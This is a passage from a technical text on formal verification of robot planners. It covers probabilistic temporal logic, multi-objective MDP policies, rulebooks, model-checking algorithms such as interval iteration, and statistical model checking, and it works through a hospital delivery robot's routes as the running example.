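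The buffer also depends on how often the planner checks the distance. Halving the time step doubles N and makes the buffer wider, even though the robot moves the same way. Neighbouring moments usually share most of their error, so the union bound counts nearly the same failure many times. The actual risk can then be far below 5%, and the planner may reject routes that are safe enough.

Dividing the risk unequally allows a smaller buffer near the stairs. If the robot is near the stairs at only two of ten moments, the designer can allow a failure probability of 2.4% at each of those and 0.025% at each of the other eight. The total is still 5%, but for Gaussian noise the buffer near the stairs shrinks from 26 to 20 centimetres. At the other moments it grows to 35 centimetres, which does not matter if the robot is a metre or more from the stairs.

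## Combining and ranking requirements

A hospital wants its delivery robot to be both safe and fast. The corridor is faster and the lift is safer, so the specification has to state how much one counts against the other. It can merge all quantities into one weighted score, set a threshold for each, put them in strict order of priority, or limit how bad the worst outcomes may be. Under each form, the better route depends on a choice that the designer has to make:

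| Form | The corridor is better if | The lift is better if |
|---|---|---|
| One score: expected value with a discount per minute and 0 for a fall | the discount factor is below about 0.993 | it is higher |
| Threshold: the faster of the routes that reach a required probability of success | the required probability is at most 0.978 | it is higher |
| Strict priority | speed comes first | success comes first |
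| Tail bound: average value of the worst runs, with a discount of 0.9 | the worst runs are more than about 3.4% of all runs | they are fewer |

### What one expected score hides

The LTL[D] formula (¬*hazard*) U₀.₉ *ward* gives each run a value that shrinks with delay and is 0 after a fall. The expected value over all runs also takes the probabilities into account. For the corridor it satisfies

v = 0.9 (0.9 + 0.08v), which gives v ≈ 0.873.

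For the lift, w = 0.9³ (0.7 + 0.3w) gives w ≈ 0.653. The score therefore ranks the corridor higher, although the robot falls in about 2% of its missions there.

Readers can't tell this from the score of 0.873, because a robot that never falls and delivers after one minute in 70% of runs and after two minutes in the other 30% gets the same score.

The designer cannot correct the ranking by giving a fall a lower value, because 0 is already the lowest. If negative values were allowed, a fall would need a value of about −10 for the lift to score higher. Rescaling those values to the range from 0 to 1 would put every safe delivery, however late, between 0.91 and 1.

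Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2015) avoid discounting in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* because a discounted total, unlike an expected completion time, has no well-defined meaning as a guarantee. The robot's score has such a meaning only if the ward actually cancels open orders at 10% per minute.

A tail bound, such as one on the conditional value at risk, depends only on the worst runs. In the worst 5% of runs, the corridor averages 0.45 and the lift only 0.31, because repeated lift trips also score badly. In the worst 2%, where every corridor run is a fall, the corridor averages 0 and the lift 0.24. So a tail bound guards against falls only if the share of runs it covers is about as small as the probability of a fall, which the designer has to know beforehand.

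### A floor under the expected value

In *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments*, Almagor and Kupferman (2016) compute policies that maximize the expected satisfaction value of an LTL[F] formula. They also consider the value of the worst run and the highest value that a policy reaches or exceeds with probability 1.

These measures can disagree. Take the robot's earlier LTL[F] formula, which gives 1 to a safe delivery without a return to the depot, 0.8 to a safe delivery after a return, and 0 to every failure:

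| Policy | Worst run | Guaranteed with probability 1 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| always corridor | 0 | 0 | 0.963 |
| corridor once, then lift | 0 | 0 | 0.964 |
| always lift | 0 | 0.8 | 0.94 |

The lift's worst run is the endless one. It has probability 0, so it does not affect the other two columns.

Almagor and Kupferman combine the last two columns by maximizing the expected value among policies whose value is almost surely at or above a chosen minimum. Without a minimum, the best policy tries the corridor once and then switches to the lift. With a minimum of 0.8, the lift is the only option left, and the expected value drops by 0.024.

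In one of their examples, a server sends four messages over a channel that may be noisy. An encoded message scores ¾. An unencoded one scores 1 if the channel is quiet and 0 if it is noisy, and the value of the run is the average of the four scores. Suppose the channel is noisy with probability 0.1 for each message. A server that never encodes has an expected value of 0.9 but guarantees a value of only 0. Encoding two messages guarantees 0.375 and lowers the expected value to 0.825, while encoding all four always gives 0.75.

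Assumptions about the environment can improve both numbers. If the noise can change only after every second message, the server can send the first message of each pair unencoded and encode the second only if it has detected noise. The expected value is then about 0.94, and the server still guarantees 0.375.

The algorithm relies on the fact that an LTL[F] formula has finitely many possible values:

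- It builds one automaton for each value and combines them all into one MDP.
- Every run of this MDP almost surely ends up in a group of states that it never leaves. The algorithm rewards each state in such a group with the highest value that a policy can secure from there with probability 1.
- It then maximizes the long-run average reward. The steps before a run settles drop out of that average, so the result is the highest expected satisfaction value.
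- To enforce a floor, it first removes every action that might lead to a state from which no policy can almost surely keep the floor.

Like synthesis for the worst run, this takes doubly exponential time.

The floor and the expected value can also apply to different formulas. A designer could require *never fall* almost surely and maximize the expected value of a formula about punctuality. But because the requirement must hold with probability 1, any floor above 0 excludes the corridor, however small its risk of a fall. If every route carries some risk, no policy meets the requirement.

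### Thresholds and the trade-off between them

In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) ask whether a single policy can satisfy several LTL formulas, each with its own required probability, which can be below 1. In their first example, a controller has two targets and chooses once among three actions. One action reaches the first target with probability 0.6 and never reaches the second. Another reaches only the second, with probability 0.8. The third reaches each target with probability 0.5.

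A controller that chooses between the first and third actions by a fair coin reaches the first target with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 and the second with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. No single action gives this pair of probabilities. The Pareto curve consists of the pairs for which no policy can raise one probability without lowering the other.

To find a suitable policy, Etessami and colleagues solve a linear program. Its variables y(s, a) are the expected number of times that the robot takes action a in state s. For every state s that is not a target, departures must equal arrivals:

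Σₐ y(s, a) = α(s) + Σ p(u, a, s) y(u, a)

Here α(s) is the probability of starting in s, p(u, a, s) is the probability that action a leads from u to s, and the second sum runs over all non-target states u and their actions. A run stops at the first target it reaches, so the expected number of arrivals at a target is the probability of reaching it. Each requirement therefore becomes a linear inequality. The policy given by a solution chooses action a in state s with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of all y(s, ·).

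The delivery robot should minimize its expected time while succeeding with probability at least 0.99. Etessami and colleagues treat only probabilities, but expected time is also a linear function of the same variables. Lacerda and colleagues combine both kinds of requirement in queries that optimize an expected total among all policies that reach a target with at least a given probability.

Let c be the expected number of corridor attempts and t the expected number of lift trips. The program is

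minimize c + 3t
subject to c + t = 1 + 0.08c + 0.3t
and 0.9c + 0.7t ≥ 0.99.

The equation simplifies to 0.92c + 0.7t = 1. Subtracting the inequality from it leaves 0.02c ≤ 0.01, so the robot can make at most 0.5 corridor attempts per mission on average. With c = 0.5, t is about 0.77 and the expected time is 2.81 minutes, compared with 4.29 minutes for a robot that always takes the lift.

One way to achieve this is to choose the corridor with probability 0.39 at every visit to the depot. Another is to choose it with probability 0.46 at the start and keep that choice for the whole mission. Both have the same expected numbers of attempts, and therefore the same expected time and a success probability of exactly 0.99.

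A policy that may choose at random never needs memory to reach targets, but other LTL requirements can need both randomness and memory. Suppose a robot patrols wing A and can leave through a one-way door to wing B. The designer wants a positive probability that it patrols A forever and a positive probability that it patrols B forever. A policy without randomness achieves only one of the two. If the robot tosses a coin at every visit to the door, it will almost surely go through at some point, so it has to toss once and remember the result.

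Etessami and colleagues show how to decide such questions in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. Computing the whole Pareto curve is harder, because even with two targets the number of corners can grow faster than any polynomial. They also show how to approximate the curve to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

### Should chance decide how safe a mission is?

In the robot's optimal mixture, the robot takes the more dangerous route on 46% of missions, chosen by a random draw. The bound of 0.99 holds, and before the draw every patient faces the same 1% chance that the robot falls. After the draw, the risk is 2.2% for missions on the more dangerous route and 0 for the others. If the draw is the first step of the model, the mixture violates a nested bound like the one for wet and dry days, which requires at least 0.99 after either result.

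The mixture is also hard to justify by weighing time against falls. If each fall counts as 147 minutes, the two routes are equally good, and at any other penalty one of them is better than the mixture. The mixture is best only because the 0.99 threshold lies between the routes' success probabilities, so a hospital that adopts it is treating the permitted 1% chance of failure as an allowance to use in full.

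Two options are better. The robot can take the lift first and switch to the corridor if the lift fails. This policy needs no coin toss, succeeds with probability 0.993 and takes 3.33 minutes on average, about half a minute longer than the mixture. Or the hospital can buy the floor sensor. The policy "corridor after 'dry', lift after 'wet'" succeeds with probability 0.996 and takes 1.76 minutes if reading the sensor takes no time. It also sends the robot down the corridor for a reason that an investigator could check after an accident.

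Random choices are harmless when they only affect convenience, such as which of two wards gets its linen first. When a linear program's solution randomizes between a safer and a riskier action, the designer should first look for more information or reconsider the threshold.

### Adding up the goals a plan misses

In the cases so far, at least one policy met every threshold. When no plan can achieve all the goals, a yes-or-no specification rules out every plan, so the planner needs a way to choose which goals to give up.

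*Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) presents a planning language for problems of this kind. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the input format of the planning competitions, and Gerevini and Long designed version 3 for the ICAPS conference's competition. According to ICAPS, the main new features are soft goals, which a valid plan may miss, and constraints on the sequence of states. These constraints resemble LTL formulas, with operators such as *sometime* and *at-most-once*.

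A planner ranks valid plans by a number that the designer defines, often a weighted sum of preference violations. In an example from Planning.wiki, a lorry should visit London before Glasgow and end its day at the depot. Violating the first preference adds 10 to the sum, and violating the second adds 5. If the planner can satisfy only one, it should have the lorry visit London before Glasgow.

Penalties can also be part of the total cost, as in a 2014 track of the International Planning Competition. If the drive back to the depot costs 6 and the penalty for not returning is 5, the lowest-cost plan leaves the lorry in Glasgow. This is reasonable for lorries, but it means that any preference, including one about safety, can be violated when satisfying it would cost more than the penalty. Requirements that must never be traded off in this way have to remain hard constraints.

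*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) uses sums for full LTL. Each formula has a reward, and the planner looks for the run whose satisfied formulas have the highest total. Trying each subset of formulas separately would be slow, since ten formulas have 1,024 subsets, so the algorithm uses a single search instead. It assumes that every action has a known outcome.

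Maximizing the sum of rewards does not guarantee that the most important formula is satisfied. Suppose delivering medicine to ward A has a reward of 5, and delivering linen to ward B and meals to ward C has a reward of 3 each. If the battery lasts either for A or for both B and C, the robot delivers the linen and meals, for a total of 6. Rewards of 4, 2 and 1 would prevent this because each is larger than the sum of the smaller ones, so maximizing the total follows a strict order of priority.

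Tůmová and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one that puts the formulas in a list and satisfies as many as possible from the top, whatever the environment does. The earlier method stops at the first formula it cannot guarantee. If ward B is closed, the robot gets no credit for visiting ward C, even if it could easily go there.

The motivating case is a car that briefly leaves its lane to pass a parked one. Because each formula is either true or false, "always stay in the lane" becomes false as soon as the car crosses the line, and the car loses the reward for it. No other part of the sum then rewards returning to the lane.

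The remedy is to measure how long a violation lasts. Lacerda and colleagues mention related work from the same year on controllers that break safety rules for as short a time as possible. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe minimum-violation synthesis in which each rule has its own penalty and each transition has a weight, usually a time or distance.

### Rules in order of importance

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed rulebooks for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Their paper *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) makes the degree of violation the basic concept. A rule assigns each outcome a number, which is 0 if the outcome complies fully and grows with the violation. For a speed limit, the number could be the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, it could be the kinetic energy the car transfers to their bodies,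 so a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes to reduce that energy.

A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between them, though some pairs may be left unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If the rules form a single ranked list, outcomes are ordered like words in a dictionary, so a rule matters only if both outcomes violate every higher-ranked rule equally.

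In one example, a car meets an obstacle in its lane. It can stop behind the obstacle, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary in a narrow or a wide arc. The rule against getting stuck has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle rank in the middle, with neither given priority over the other. This rulebook ranks stopping last and the narrow arc above the wide one, but it does not rank squeezing past against either arc. Giving lane keeping priority over clearance makes squeezing past the best option, while the opposite priority makes the narrow arc best.

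Censi and colleagues prove that three changes never reverse a strict preference already in the rulebook: adding a priority, merging rules of equal rank (for instance into a weighted sum), and adding a new rule below all others. A regulator can therefore publish a short rulebook, and manufacturers can add details without overruling it.

In one experiment, the ranking of requirements determined whether a planner kept a car in its lane or swerved. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when the planner received false input that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching slowly. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 13 metres to stop, so it must hit one of them. If all collisions count equally, the planner swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path leaves more room to brake and the impact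 is slower. If avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ranks above avoiding those that others cause, the planner keeps the car in its lane, even though the impact is faster.

The second rulebook ranks avoiding blame above physical safety, and the formalism does not mark this as a mistake. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not settle such questions alone, and that national and global regulations should set priorities concerning safety and liability after an informed public debate. This would be demanding because there are many rules to rank. Their production code had about 15, but they estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in a dozen priority groups.

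Strict priority also lets a tiny improvement in one rule outweigh any loss in the rules below it. The way a rule is defined can limit this effect. In the overtaking experiment, the clearance rule has a value of 0 once the car keeps a chosen distance from the obstacle, so extra clearance no longer justifies a longer path. Below that distance, one more centimetre still outweighs a detour of any length.

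### Success, then progress, then speed

A rulebook ranks outcomes, but a robot has to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Lacerda and colleagues rank policies in an MDP instead. The task is a co-safe LTL formula, which means that every run that satisfies it does so after finitely many steps. They prefer the policy with the highest probability of completing the task, and break ties first by higher expected progress and then by lower expected cost.

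A robot's progress is measured on the automaton that tracks the formula. The distance of an automaton state from completion is roughly the number of steps still needed, where a step counts less if more combinations of atomic propositions allow it. The robot makes progress when it reduces this distance by a step that it cannot undo, so going back and forth does not count as progress.

The three goals require three successive calculations, each constrained to keep the best values found by the previous ones. The thresholds are then the extreme values that a policy can reach, and Lacerda and colleagues show that a policy without random choices is always enough. For the delivery robot, only the lift achieves the highest success probability, which is 1, so the first calculation is enough to choose it.

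In the test, a robot had to visit three rooms in an office and never block a fire exit. Each door was open with probability 0.9. One direct connection led to the fire exit with probability 0.2, so the policy took a detour around it. When the robot found a door closed, it went on to the next room. It completed the task with probability 0.729, which is the probability that all three doors were open (0.9³), so only closed doors could make it fail.

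The expected time was 11.8 minutes, but this average combines 13.8 minutes for complete missions with 6.4 for failed ones. Failed missions are shorter because the robot makes one less trip when a door is closed. Lacerda and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two times separately. Computing the policy took about nine minutes, mostly for the second and third calculations. Their later paper, *Nested Value Iteration for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, proposes a new algorithm for the same three goals.

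The method's weakness is that it measures progress by the shape of the automaton, not by what the rooms are for. This works well when every step is one more room, but a robot that can no longer complete its round gets as much credit for the post room as for intensive care. *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost* (Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, 2015) lets the user assign costs to atomic propositions and derives the cost of a violation from them. This distinguishes between the rooms, but the user has to choose the weights again.

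Putting success first can also add a lot of time for a tiny increase in the chance of success. If the corridor's risk of a fall were one in a billion, the robot would still take the lift, adding 3.2 minutes per delivery, or more than 5,000 years of delivery time for each fall avoided. A designer could instead accept any policy whose success probability is within 0.01 of the best. For the delivery robot, this gives the same 0.99 threshold as before, and the fastest policy that meets it chooses randomly between the corridor and the lift.

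## Checking a policy against a model

One or two equations are enough to find the delivery robot's probabilities, but a model of a whole hospital needs an algorithm. A model checker applies the policy to the model to get a Markov chain, finds the states whose probability of success is 0 or 1, and solves linear equations for the rest. For an LTL formula, it also translates the formula into an automaton and combines it with the model. The same combination can be used to find the best policy.

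### From a policy to a probability

Suppose the robot tries the corridor once and takes the lift whenever it returns to the depot. Its choice at the depot depends on whether it has already tried the corridor, so the Markov chain needs two copies of the depot state, *first try* and *retry*. With *lift 1*, *lift 2*, *ward* and *hazard*, the chain has six states. The procedure also works for a learned planner if engineers can list the action it picks in every state.

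For the requirement (¬*hazard*) U *ward*, two searches of the graph come before any arithmetic:

- Search backwards from the ward without passing through the hazard. Every state that the search misses has probability 0. Here that is only the hazard.
- Search backwards from the states with probability 0 without passing through the ward. Every state that this search misses has probability 1. Here those are *retry*, *lift 1*, *lift 2* and the ward.

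Only *first try* remains. For each remaining state s, the probability of success satisfies

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) x(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. For *first try* this gives x = 0.9 × 1 + 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98.

The searches save time, and the search for probability 0 is also necessary for a correct answer. If a robot waits at the depot forever, the equation for that state is x = x, which every number satisfies, although the robot's probability of success is 0. Once the states with probability 0 are removed, the equations have exactly one solution.

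The algorithm checks a PCTL formula with nested bounds from the inside out, repeating the calculation for each bound. For example, P≥0.9 [(P≤0.01 [X *hazard*]) U *ward*] limits the risk of every step before the ward. The algorithm first computes each state's probability of a hazard in the next step and labels the states where it is at most 0.01. It then treats that label as an atomic proposition in the outer formula. "Next" takes one round of multiplication, a step-bounded until takes k rounds, and an until without a deadline takes the searches and the equations.

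### Automata for LTL

"The robot delivers again and again and never meets the hazard" is the LTL formula

G F *ward* ∧ G ¬*hazard*.

Reaching one particular state does not settle whether a run satisfies it, so the algorithm translates the formula into an automaton that reads the labels of the run. Three automaton states are enough:

| Automaton state | Situation |
|---|---|
| *waiting* | no hazard so far, and the robot is not at the ward |
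| *delivered* | no hazard so far, and the robot is at the ward |
| *failed* | a hazard has occurred, now or earlier |

The automaton accepts a run if the run visits *delivered* infinitely often. It never leaves *failed*.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues use a deterministic Rabin automaton for LTL in general. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs (L, K) of sets of automaton states. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits L only finitely often and K infinitely often. For the patrol, one pair is enough, with L empty and K containing only *delivered*.

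The automaton has to be deterministic, which means that from any state, each label leads to exactly one next state. A nondeterministic automaton for F G *wifi* would guess the moment from which the connection holds for good. In a probabilistic model, it would have to guess before the random outcomes that determine whether the guess is right.

Each state of the product of the model and the automaton is a pair (s, q), where s is a model state and q is an automaton state. If an action leads from s to s′ with some probability, it leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the state the automaton enters from q on reading the label of s′.

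### A patrol that never ends

To patrol, the robot must be able to return from the ward to the depot. Suppose the return takes one minute and carries no risk, and a fall still ends the robot's work for good. The product then has five reachable states, because each model state occurs with only one automaton state.

Under a fixed policy, the product is a Markov chain. A finite Markov chain almost surely enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it then visits every state in that set infinitely often. The probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the probability of entering a final set that meets the acceptance condition. If the robot always takes the corridor, the only final set is {*hazard*}, which does not contain *delivered*, so the probability is 0. If it always takes the lift, the final set consists of the depot, both lift states and the ward, and it contains *delivered*,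 so the probability is 1.

To find the best policy, the algorithm looks for end components. An end component is a set of product states, with some of their actions, in which a policy can stay forever and from each of which it can reach all the others. The algorithm finds the largest ones by elimination:

- Split the product into groups of states that can all reach one another. The patrol has two, {*depot*, *lift 1*, *lift 2*, *ward*} and {*hazard*}.
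- Delete every action that may lead out of its group. The corridor may lead to the hazard, so it goes.
- Delete every state that has no actions left, and repeat until nothing changes. The depot still has the lift, so the larger group survives.

An end component is accepting if a policy can stay in it and satisfy the acceptance condition. The surviving group is accepting because it contains *delivered*. In a building without a lift, deleting the corridor would leave the depot with no action and then the ward with no successor, so no accepting component would remain.

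The best policy maximizes the probability of reaching an accepting end component and, once inside, keeps visiting all of its states. In the patrol example, the robot starts inside one and only has to avoid the corridor. A memoryless policy on the product achieves the maximum probability, so the robot only has to remember the automaton state until it reaches the component. For example, a robot that must visit wards A and B in either order can choose differently at the depot depending on which visit the automaton has recorded.

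The same procedure checks a requirement over all policies. The lowest probability of satisfying a formula is 1 minus the highest probability of satisfying its negation. For the patrol, the lowest probability is 0 because some policies use the corridor.

### "Always" under a persistent risk

The robot may complete many deliveries before it falls, even though the corridor's long-run probability is 0. Each delivery succeeds with probability 45/46, so the robot completes n deliveries without a fall with probability (45/46)ⁿ. This drops below one half at the 32nd delivery, from 0.506 to 0.495. After a week of 30 deliveries a day, it is about 0.01.

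Any constant risk gives the same limit. If each delivery carried a one-in-a-billion risk of a fall, a robot making 30 deliveries a day would take some 63,000 years to reach the point where a fall was more likely than not, but the probability of it patrolling forever without a fall would still be 0. On a finite Markov chain, G ¬*hazard* has a positive probability only if the robot can reach a set of states in which the hazard is impossible.

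An "always" requirement can therefore make synthesis useless. If every action that keeps the patrol going carries some risk of a fall, every policy satisfies the requirement with probability 0, and the algorithm can return the most dangerous one as optimal. The designer can avoid this by limiting the requirement to a shift, a year or the robot's service life, or by bounding the long-run rate of falls.

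### How the work grows

Checking a PCTL formula on a Markov chain takes time linear in the length of the formula and polynomial in the number of states, with an additional factor for the largest step bound. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the time on MDPs is also linear in the formula and polynomial in the model if no temporal operator occurs inside another.

Checking full LTL takes more computation. In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995) studied how hard it is to decide whether a system satisfies an LTL formula with probability 1. For Markov chains, their algorithm takes time linear in the chain and exponential in the formula, and they also show that the problem can be solved in polynomial memory. For MDPs, the time is polynomial in the model and doubly exponential in the formula. They prove that the MDP problem is complete for doubly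 exponential time, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. The extra exponential comes from making the formula's automaton deterministic.

These bounds are usually less limiting than they sound because requirements tend to be short. The patrol's automaton, for example, has three states. The number of model states is more often the obstacle. One delivery robot has five states, so ten robots together have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. If all ten enter the corridor at once, that single joint action has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible outcomes.

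Faruq (2021), in *Verified Multi-Robot Planning Under Uncertainty*, makes the same point about robot teams and adds that each source of uncertainty also enlarges the model. Most planners for such teams first assign tasks to robots and then plan each robot's route. This keeps the models small but can miss a better division of the work. One of Faruq's three methods works this way, with the robots bidding for tasks in an auction before they plan. The other two assign tasks and plan routes together, one by sampling and the other with a model that treats the robots one after another. All three can reallocate tasks when a robot fails.

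### When value iteration stops too early

Solving the equations exactly is slow for large models, so most tools use value iteration and stop once the estimates hardly change.

An algorithm that stops when its estimates hardly change can stop far from the correct value. Suppose a robot is stuck in a crowd. In each step it stays where it is with probability 0.998, reaches its goal with probability 0.001, and fails with probability 0.001. Goal and failure are equally likely, so the probability of eventually reaching the goal is 0.5. The first update raises the estimate from 0 to 0.001. If the stopping tolerance is 0.001, the algorithm stops and returns 0.001.

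After any update in this example, the remaining error is 499 times the last change, so a tolerance of 0.000001 would still leave an error of about 0.0005. With a discount factor of 0.9, the remaining error is at most nine times the last change in any model. Success probabilities are not discounted, so no fixed multiple of the last change bounds the error for all models.

Value iteration from below underestimates the probability of reaching the target, which is harmless if the target is the ward but dangerous if it is the hazard. In the crowd example, the tool would report a 0.1% risk of failure when the true risk is 50%.

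Established model checkers have returned answers with errors far larger than the tolerance they were given. In *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), Quatmann and Katoen ran the model checkers PRISM and Storm on a small Markov decision process whose correct answer is 0.75. With a tolerance of 0.000001, both returned 0.7248. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule for value iteration until about a decade earlier.

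### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration repairs the stopping rule by running the same updates twice. One sequence starts from 0 and stays below the true value, and the other starts from 1 and stays above it. The algorithm stops when the two are less than 2ε apart and returns the midpoint, which is then within ε of the truth. For the robot in the crowd:

| Updates | Lower bound | Upper bound |
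|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 0.432 | 0.568 |
| 3,105 | 0.499 | 0.501 |

The upper bound may not converge if the robot can wait. Suppose the robot can only wait at the depot or take the corridor. The best policy succeeds with probability 0.978, but the upper bound at the depot stays at 1, because waiting leads back to the depot. The algorithm must first merge each end component into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out. Here, this removes the waiting action, and the upper bound then falls to 0.978.

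Interval iteration can be slow. PRISM and Storm both needed roughly 300,000 iterations on a small MDP from Quatmann and Katoen, who instead compute, for each state, the probability of reaching the target within k steps and the probability of still being undecided after k steps. The crowded robot reaches its goal in one step with probability 0.001 and remains undecided with probability 0.998. Among outcomes decided in the first step, the share of successes is 0.001/(1 − 0.998) = 0.5. The undecided cases start again from the same state, so they succeed at the same rate, and a single step gives the exact answer. In larger models, the lowest and highest of these shares over all undecided states give the two bounds. Their method was about 20% faster on average across their benchmarks.

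Small probabilities need a relative error tolerance. If the probability of a fall is 0.0000001, an answer of 0 is within an absolute tolerance of 0.000001 but useless. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) describes a version of the method that stops when the bounds differ by at most a chosen fraction of the value. Even with sound bounds, this method cannot decide whether the robot in the crowd example meets a threshold of exactly 0.5, because the interval contains 0.5 after every update.

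*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) proves interval iteration and its preprocessing correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the algorithm to interval MDPs.

### What the tools can do

Linear programming and policy iteration are the main alternatives to value iteration, and both are exact in theory. The linear program has one variable per state and one inequality per action, and is solvable in polynomial time, whereas value iteration can take exponential time. Policy iteration evaluates a policy, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until nothing improves.

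In practice, linear programming and policy iteration can both give wrong results. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues test them in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* on a model with two chains of n states. Each step along a chain has a 1/2 chance of returning to the start, and a second action jumps to the end, where success and failure are equally likely. The highest and lowest probabilities of success over all policies are 2/3 and 1/3. With default settings, the widely used solver Gurobi returned correct results only up to n = 18, policy iteration in Storm up to n = 20, and SoPlex, the most robust solver tested, up to n = 34. Beyond those sizes, they usually returned about 1/2 for both probabilities.

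Gurobi first fails on a model with 39 states, an extreme case that Hartmanns and colleagues designed to be hard. Even so, a user cannot tell from a model's size whether the result is reliable. Storm's exact arithmetic gave correct results but took longer to run. The study finds no single best algorithm and recommends optimistic value iteration as a sensible default. This variant runs ordinary value iteration, uses the result to guess an upper bound, and then checks the guess.

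Tools get much of their speed by shrinking the model first. Graph searches are enough to check the lift policy, without any arithmetic. A tool can also merge states that behave equivalently, or solve groups of states in order, starting with those at the end of a run.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026) demonstrates Storm on a cooperative children's game in which players must pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. Each turn depends on a die roll, and players have a choice only when the die shows a basket, which lets them pick any fruit. A reduced game with two trees, two pieces of fruit on each and a raven two steps away has 90 states, while the full game has around 22,500. The user writes the rules in Python, and the software generates the states and transitions. Storm computes probabilities, expected rewards and trade-offs between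 several objectives, and it also handles interval MDPs and POMDPs.

It can also return the best policy, which the user can then check against other requirements. For the delivery robot, a search for the highest probability of safe delivery would return the lift policy. A second query on that policy's Markov chain would give its average delivery time, 4.29 minutes.

### Service robots in an office

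A robot that works in the same building for months can collect the data for its own model. In *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019) use a map whose nodes are places in the building. For each connection, a model learned from earlier trips predicts the probability of getting through and the expected travel time at a given time of day. These predictions become the transitions and costs of an MDP. The planner, built on PRISM, then ranks policies by success, progress and time, as in the group's earlier work.

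Time of day can matter even if it does not affect the risk of a single attempt. Suppose that visitors block the delivery robot's corridor at noon, so an attempt leads to the ward with probability only 0.5 and back to the depot with probability 0.48. The risk of a fall stays at 0.02 per attempt, but the robot needs almost two attempts per delivery on average, so the risk per delivery rises from 2.2% to 3.8%. A model that averages over the whole day would not show this increase at noon.

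Lacerda and colleagues ran the system on a robot that performed service tasks in an office for long periods. Their method predicts the probability of success, the expected times to success and to failure, and the places where the robot may end up. Operators can compare these predictions with the robot's logs, and a large discrepancy is a reason to update the model.

Counting successful missions is a weak test of such predictions. If the delivery robot succeeds in 98 of 100 missions, the result fits the prediction of 0.978 well, but a robot with a true success probability of 0.95 would do at least as well in about 12% of 100-mission trials. Travel times recorded for each connection are more informative, because a mission that crosses ten connections yields ten measurements and they show where the model is inaccurate.

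Lacerda and colleagues argue that planners which replan after something unexpected happens scale better but lack the guarantees that safe deployment requires. The guarantees from their own method hold for the model, so their value depends on whether the learned probabilities still describe the building.

### The model and the building

The guarantee from these calculations is only as good as the model. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues say the most significant barrier to certification is getting the formal model to agree with the assumptions made earlier in the design. More precise arithmetic does not make the model more accurate, so if someone guessed the risk of a fall, a result of 0.978261 is no more trustworthy than 0.98.

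Gao, Abate and colleagues (2020) explain in *Temporal Logic Trees for Model Checking and Control Synthesis* that a result for a finite model carries over to the continuous system only if there is a proven relation between the two, for example that the finite model includes every behaviour of the continuous system. Such proofs often need strong stability conditions, which few practical systems meet, and the number of cells in the finite model grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their method therefore works directly on the continuous system, but it still needs equations of motion that match the robot.

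A defender of this method can reply that every prediction about a robot rests on assumptions, and that building a model at least requires engineers to write them down. An engineer can measure the 0.02 in the robot's table, replace it with an interval and compute the worst case. This helps when the numbers are in doubt, but not when the model lacks a transition that nobody thought to include.

The endless patrol by lift, for example, has a probability of 1 only because the table gives the lift no risk of a fall. If each delivery in fact carries a one-in-a-million risk, the true probability of an endless patrol is 0, but the probability of a year without a fall, at 30 deliveries a day, is still 0.989. A small omission in the model can therefore have much less effect on a requirement with a time limit than on one that must hold forever.

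## Checking planners by their runs

A model checker needs the action that a planner picks in every state. Engineers usually cannot list these actions for a large neural network or a language model, but they can run the planner many times and check the formula on each run.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of success from simulated runs. Engineers choose a requirement with a deadline, such as (¬*hazard*) U≤12 *ward*, simulate N independent runs and evaluate the formula on each one. The estimate is the share of runs that satisfy the formula. N depends on the accuracy the engineers want, but not on the size of the model.

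Hoeffding's inequality, which also gives intervals for learned transition probabilities, guarantees an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating a success probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs. This may not be enough to compare the robot's two routes. The robot succeeds within twelve minutes with probability 0.978 by the corridor and 0.992 by the lift, so two estimates with errors of up to 0.01 could rank the routes in the wrong order. Estimating each probability to within 0.001 at the same confidence takes about 1.84 million runs.

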